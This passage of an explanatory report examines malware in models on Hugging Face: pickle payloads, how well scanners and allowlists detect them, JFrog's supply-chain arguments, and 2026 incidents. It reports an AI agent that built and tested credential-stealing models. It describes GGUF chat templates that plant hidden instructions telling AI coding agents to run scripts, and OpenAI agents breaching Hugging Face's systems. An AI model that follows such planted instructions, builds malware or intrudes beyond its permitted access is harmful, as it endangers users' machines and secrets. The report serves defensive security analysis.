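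Kellas and colleagues compared PickleBall with PyTorch's weights-only loader and two scanners, ModelScan and ModelTracer, but did not test JFrog's scanner. ModelScan searches files for operations on a blocklist, while ModelTracer runs each model and monitors its system calls.

| Tool | Malicious models stopped, out of 84 | Harmless models allowed, out of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 236 |
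| ModelTracer | 44 | 252 |
| Weights-only loader | 84 | 157 |
| PickleBall | 84 | 201 |

The results support both sides of the dispute. Both allowlist tools stopped every attack, and neither scanner did. But PickleBall rejected one in five harmless models. It loaded only 15 of the 51 models made with YOLOv11, a popular image-recognition library, largely because the library's component names are inconsistent. The researchers also had to manually edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before PickleBall could analyse them properly.

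PickleBall's perfect score against attacks also needs some caution, because none of the 84 malicious models came from an attacker trying to defeat it. Scanners had found 82 of these on Hugging Face, and Kellas and colleagues built the other two to get past scanners. They acknowledge that someone might be able to combine permitted functions into an attack, though they knew of no case.

Pradhan and colleagues tested a different weakness with ShadowPickle, a set of attacks that put part of the malicious code outside the model file, either in a package the user installs or in a file that accompanies the model. Neither PickleScan nor ModelScan flagged any of their 3,000 test models. JFrog's scanner on Hugging Face also missed the examples the researchers uploaded there. An updated blocklist could catch a package once someone had reported it, but an attacker can publish another under a new name.

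Allowlists mostly did better. The weights-only loader rejected all 2,000 models that used an unfamiliar package or an accompanying file. It caught only 39 of the 1,000 that relied on a tampered copy of a module already on its allowlist, because it checks the module's name but not its code.

That attack requires the victim to install the tampered package first. Installing a package can itself run code, as JFrog notes, so an attacker whose package is installed may not need a malicious model. The result therefore supports checking everything users install when following a model's instructions more than it supports abandoning allowlists.

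ModelTracer caught 2,681 of the 3,000 models (89%), although it had caught only about half of the malicious models in the PickleBall study. It monitors a few kinds of activity, such as starting programs and opening network connections, and does not flag payloads that only read or write files. A scanner's detection rate on one collection of attacks is therefore a poor guide to its performance on another.

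### What safer loading leaves exposed

PyTorch's weights-only default should stop payloads like the one in goober2, but some users have to turn it off. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered models only in pickle form. In 219 of them, or 15.4%, at least one model would not load under the default rules. People downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month. The default also covers only PyTorch's loader. Users of scikit-learn, another machine-learning library, often load models directly with pickle or Joblib, without that restriction.

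Safetensors goes further by leaving out code altogether, but the user still needs code that defines the model's structure. If that code comes from the same stranger as the safetensors file, the format has merely shifted the trust problem, as Digregorio and colleagues put it. Many repositories also keep a pickle copy next to the safetensors version for older software. In March 2025, about 45% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads still contained a pickle model.

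Software that reads models can have flaws whatever the format. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that model files could exploit vulnerabilities in code from NVIDIA, Salesforce and the researchers behind FlexTok. All three have since fixed their code. Safetensors and the weights-only setting cannot detect a model whose numbers someone has altered to produce wrong answers to particular inputs, because the file contains only the kind of data both are designed to accept.

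## Are model hubs a serious supply-chain risk?

JFrog's case for treating model hubs as a supply-chain risk doesn't depend on an exact count of malicious models. It has five steps:

1. A model that an organisation downloads and builds into its software is a dependency, like a package of someone else's code.
2. Anyone can publish a model on a hub.
3. Loading some models runs code.
4. Many organisations do little to check the models they take in.
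5. Organisations should therefore control models the way they control packages.

It is well established that anyone can publish models on Hugging Face and that loading a model can run code. The Next Web described the hub's openness as the source of both its value and its vulnerability. It is less clear how much organisations depend on hubs and how poorly they check what they download. JFrog's advice is reasonable for anyone who downloads models, but its figures exaggerate how many organisations do, and there is little evidence of harm so far.

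### How much do organisations depend on hubs?

JFrog counted 1.4 million new models on Hugging Face in 2025, second only to the 2.2 million additions to Docker Hub, a registry of ready-to-run software. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) announced a $12.9 billion deal to buy the company and said that more than 200,000 companies use its platform.

JFrog's data on its own cloud customers suggests much lighter use. Hugging Face's share of their upload and download requests rounds to 0%, compared with 33% for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. The customers stored about 44,000 Hugging Face files out of 18.2 billion in total, or roughly 1 in 415,000. Hugging Face traffic grew almost thirteenfold in a year, and JFrog concluded that models were entering company software "at scale". That may be right, but growth from such a low base doesn't show it yet.

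These figures also leave out anyone who downloads a model directly from Hugging Face without going through JFrog's service, which is the behaviour that worries JFrog most. A survey gives a broader view. Early in 2026 Atomik Research, a market research agency that JFrog hired, asked 1,508 IT professionals how their organisations mainly used AI models:

| Main way of using AI models | Share of respondents |
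|---|---|
| A commercial service run by another company | 43% |
| Models they trained themselves, on their own systems | 23% |
| Open models from places like Hugging Face, on their own systems | 19% |
| Commercial models, on their own systems | 11% |
| No AI models | 4% |

The middle three rows make up the 53% that JFrog's summary counted as users of public registries. JFrog's *The Governance Gap Between Your Policy and Your Pipeline* (2026), a blog post about the same survey, gives the more accurate figure of "nearly 1 in 5".

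Even so, the share of organisations that ever use a hub is probably higher than 19%. A company that mainly pays for a commercial service may also download a few models, and one that trains its own may start from a downloaded model. The survey also covered only employers with at least 1,000 staff and 50 software developers. Its results don't cover universities and start-ups, which may download models more freely.

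Models also spread differently from packages. Installing one package often brings in others automatically, so a JavaScript project can contain many packages its developers never chose, and a single compromised package can reach a large number of projects. A model is usually downloaded because somebody picked it. The comparison with packages is a good argument for checking incoming models, but it doesn't show that an attack through a model would spread as far.

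### What the npm comparison shows

JFrog counted 171,592 malicious npm packages in 2025, about 350 times the 495 malicious models it counted on Hugging Face. That gap doesn't show that model hubs hardly matter by comparison, because JFrog called package count "the least useful measure of supply chain risk", and the year's attacks support that view.

One npm campaign, called Big Red, consisted of about 80,000 packages, nearly half the year's total. JFrog found no payload in them aimed at users and thought the campaign might have been a rehearsal. Another attack, s1ngularity, leaked 83,000 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, through just eight packages. A third, Qix, used 25 packages, and the compromised versions had more than 2.5 million downloads.

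If counts are a poor measure of risk, the 495 malicious models can't show that hubs are dangerous either. Yet JFrog repeatedly cites that number as a reason to doubt organisations' controls. JFrog prefers to measure risk by the damage attacks did, and by that measure npm is a far greater risk than model hubs. JFrog's comparison of the year's main campaigns includes no attack through a model hub.

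The npm attacks did so much damage partly because the attackers hijacked packages that people already trusted. In s1ngularity, they exploited a badly configured build system to steal a project's publishing key, then released malicious packages under the project's name. The equivalent on Hugging Face would be taking over the account behind a popular model.

JFrog searched public software repositories for access keys that people had left in files by mistake. It found 524 for Hugging Face, of which 454 (87%) still worked. JFrog warned that a thief could use such a key to alter an organisation's models, although it reported no case of this happening. The exposed keys are a better reason for concern than the 495 malicious models, because they could let an attacker tamper with a model that already has many users instead of having to attract users to a new upload.

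### Do organisations check models badly?

In the survey, 96% of respondents said their organisation kept a list of approved models (JFrog's summary gives 97%), and only 3% said that anyone could use anything. This seems to contradict JFrog's warnings, but JFrog replied that an approved list is not a security control if nobody scans the models on it for payloads.

That is a fair point, but the available answers didn't distinguish between lists that organisations scan and lists they don't. JFrog's other argument, that the 495 malicious models cast doubt on the high figure, is wrong because a malicious model on a public hub isn't necessarily on anyone's approved list, and JFrog gave no example of one that was.

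JFrog has better grounds for doubt in other answers to the survey. Only 40% of respondents said their organisation used tools to detect malicious packages, about the same as a year earlier. People also don't always know what their employer does. Among senior executives, 64% said their organisation used at least seven programming languages, compared with 35% of staff without management roles. Given that disagreement, their answers about model controls may not be reliable either.

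Stricter controls also slow developers down. Half of the respondents said that developers typically wait a week or longer for approval of a new open-source package, down from 68% a year earlier. JFrog acknowledged that long waits tempt developers to bypass the process. The approved list doesn't protect a data scientist who does this to get a model.

### JFrog's commercial interest

JFrog recommends that organisations route all downloads from public registries through a central proxy, which stores copies and can screen them before they reach anyone's machine. JFrog sells such a proxy, Artifactory, and the screening tools Curation and Xray. Its blog post about the survey ends by presenting four JFrog products as the remedy for the gaps the post describes.

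JFrog therefore benefits when readers believe that hubs are dangerous and that their own checks are inadequate. This is a good reason to be cautious about its survey summaries, which can present 19% as 53%. It matters less for JFrog's technical claims, because other people can test them. PickleScan's developer fixed the flaws that JFrog reported, and Zhao and colleagues found reverse shells on Hugging Face with their own detection system.

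An organisation can follow the advice without buying from JFrog, since other companies sell similar proxies. According to JFrog, cybersecurity agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada have also jointly advised businesses to scan pre-trained models for harmful code.

### How Hugging Face responded

JFrog (2025) announced a scanning partnership with Hugging Face in March 2025. The two companies had worked together since 2023. DEVOPSdigest reported that they planned to scan every model before users downloaded it and mark safer models with a "JFrog Certified" checkmark. The partnership gave Hugging Face another defence and put JFrog's name in front of millions of potential customers.

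Hugging Face accepts JFrog's basic technical point. It warns in its documentation that formats such as pickle make sharing models "potentially dangerous", though it doesn't treat all code in a model file as malicious.

Julien Chaumond, Hugging Face's chief technology officer, said in the joint announcement that AI had long been a researchers' field with "quite basic" security practices. Chaumond said that as AI became more popular, more "potentially bad actors" might target the AI community and Hugging Face in particular. The prediction is plausible, and Chaumond was well placed to see attacks on the site, but Chaumond gave no figures and the announcement promoted a security product.

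Hugging Face has since added more scanners. VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files with many security tools, announced in October that its results would appear on the hub. But Hugging Face still lets anyone upload to the site. A clean result means only that the scanners found nothing, and Pradhan and colleagues easily got test attacks past JFrog's scanner.

### The fake OpenAI release of May 2026

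The most widely reported attack of 2026 worked without the victim loading a model. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the AI security company HiddenLayer, describes a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter that the company found on 7 May. The attackers had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added an instruction to download the repository and run a script.

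The script first displayed fake training output to look legitimate. On Windows, it then fetched a hidden command from a public text-sharing site, which started a chain of further downloads ending with a program that stole saved passwords, browser cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and other sensitive files. On Linux and macOS, the attack failed without a visible error.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer concluded that these numbers were "almost certainly artificially inflated", and all but ten of the accounts that liked the repository had names that followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. Its findings don't support the claim in TechRadar's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* that the malware was distributed to "more than 240,000 computers".

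Even an accurate download count would not show how many people were infected. A person can download a file several times, and JFrog notes that one automated build system can fetch the same package thousands of times a day. Here, users also had to run the script on Windows to be infected. HiddenLayer identified no victims, although some people may well have followed the instructions before Hugging Face removed the repository. The same caution applies to the 2.5 million downloads in the Qix attack on npm. The 83,000 secrets leaked through s1ngularity are much more direct evidence of harm.

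HiddenLayer also found six related repositories, which another account had uploaded in April, and a possible connection to an earlier attack through npm. A web address used in the Hugging Face campaign had distributed malware that contacted a server known from the npm attack. If the same group carried out both, that would support JFrog's view that attackers see model hubs and package registries as similar targets. Safer model formats would not have helped against the Hugging Face campaign, because the malicious code was in an ordinary script that the user had to run.

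### An AI agent that leaked its own keys

In November, JFrog reported an attack that an AI agent had apparently built, uploaded and tested; ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the findings. On 24 November, a new account published what looked like a version of Llama, Meta's family of language models. The files contained code that stole passwords and access keys from the machine that loaded the model.

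The main method relied on trust\_remote\_code, a setting in Hugging Face's transformers library that lets a model's repository supply its own Python code. If a user switched the setting on, the malicious code ran before the library read any weights. The attacker had also put the code in two pickle files, but PyTorch's current default would have blocked those.

The stolen data went to a repository on Hugging Face, so the attacker didn't need a separate server. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine, in what JFrog took to be a test. It published the agent's task list, its access key for an AI service and a database password. These showed that the agent was ARTEX, an AI system for carrying out cyberattacks, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog could not identify the person directing it.

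Five hours later, the account published a second malicious model, which contained only code and no weights. Hugging Face displayed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the code had sent back data from anyone else.

The figure of 13 repositories is another misleading count. Two held the fake models, nine were tests of how software handles malformed files, and the other two appear from their names to have been for storing stolen data. The case is worrying mainly because it suggests that attacks can take little effort. An agent that can produce and test a new attack within hours can keep trying until one gets past the scanners.

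### Five malicious models among 3.27 million

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reported that the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The models had 2,428 downloads by the following day and were still online.

Both accounts exploited the chat template, a small program stored with the model that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. The template can add instructions that the user never sees. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that the template in three models from an account called timdedid responded to the words "What is" by adding an instruction to download and run a script. The instruction was meant for AI coding agents with permission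 to run commands.

The other account, Mir2k, hid a remote-control program for Windows at the end of two model files, after the weights, in a part that software for loading GGUF files never reads. On 26 November, the attacker changed the templates so that the models would begin every answer with a command. If a user copied and ran the command, it would extract and start the hidden program.

The two Mir2k models accounted for 1,946 of the downloads. Copies from before 26 November contained the hidden program but not the template that displayed the command, so simply using one would not have started the attack. The headline reads "2400+ Victims", but Düzgün acknowledged that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and that the number of affected users could be lower.

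These attacks support JFrog's warning that a GGUF model can be dangerous when someone uses it, even if loading it is safe. Safetensors would prevent only part of the Mir2k attack. The Safetensors loader rejects files with extra data at the end, but Safetensors models can come with the same kind of chat template.

Malspark's count of five malicious models among 3.27 million doesn't contradict JFrog's count of 495. The tool Malspark released with its results looks for altered templates and hidden data in GGUF files, so its count probably covers only these attacks, not every malicious model on the site.

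### When the hub itself is the target

In all three cases, the attackers uploaded something new and needed someone to choose it. An intruder inside the hub's own systems could instead alter models that people already use, and avoiding unfamiliar accounts would not protect against this. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) confirms that AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's internal systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agents tampered with public models.

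The incident also involved Artifactory, the kind of proxy that JFrog recommends. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) confirms that OpenAI's models had found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, which JFrog then patched. A proxy can keep malicious models away from an organisation's staff, but the organisation also has to keep the proxy itself secure.
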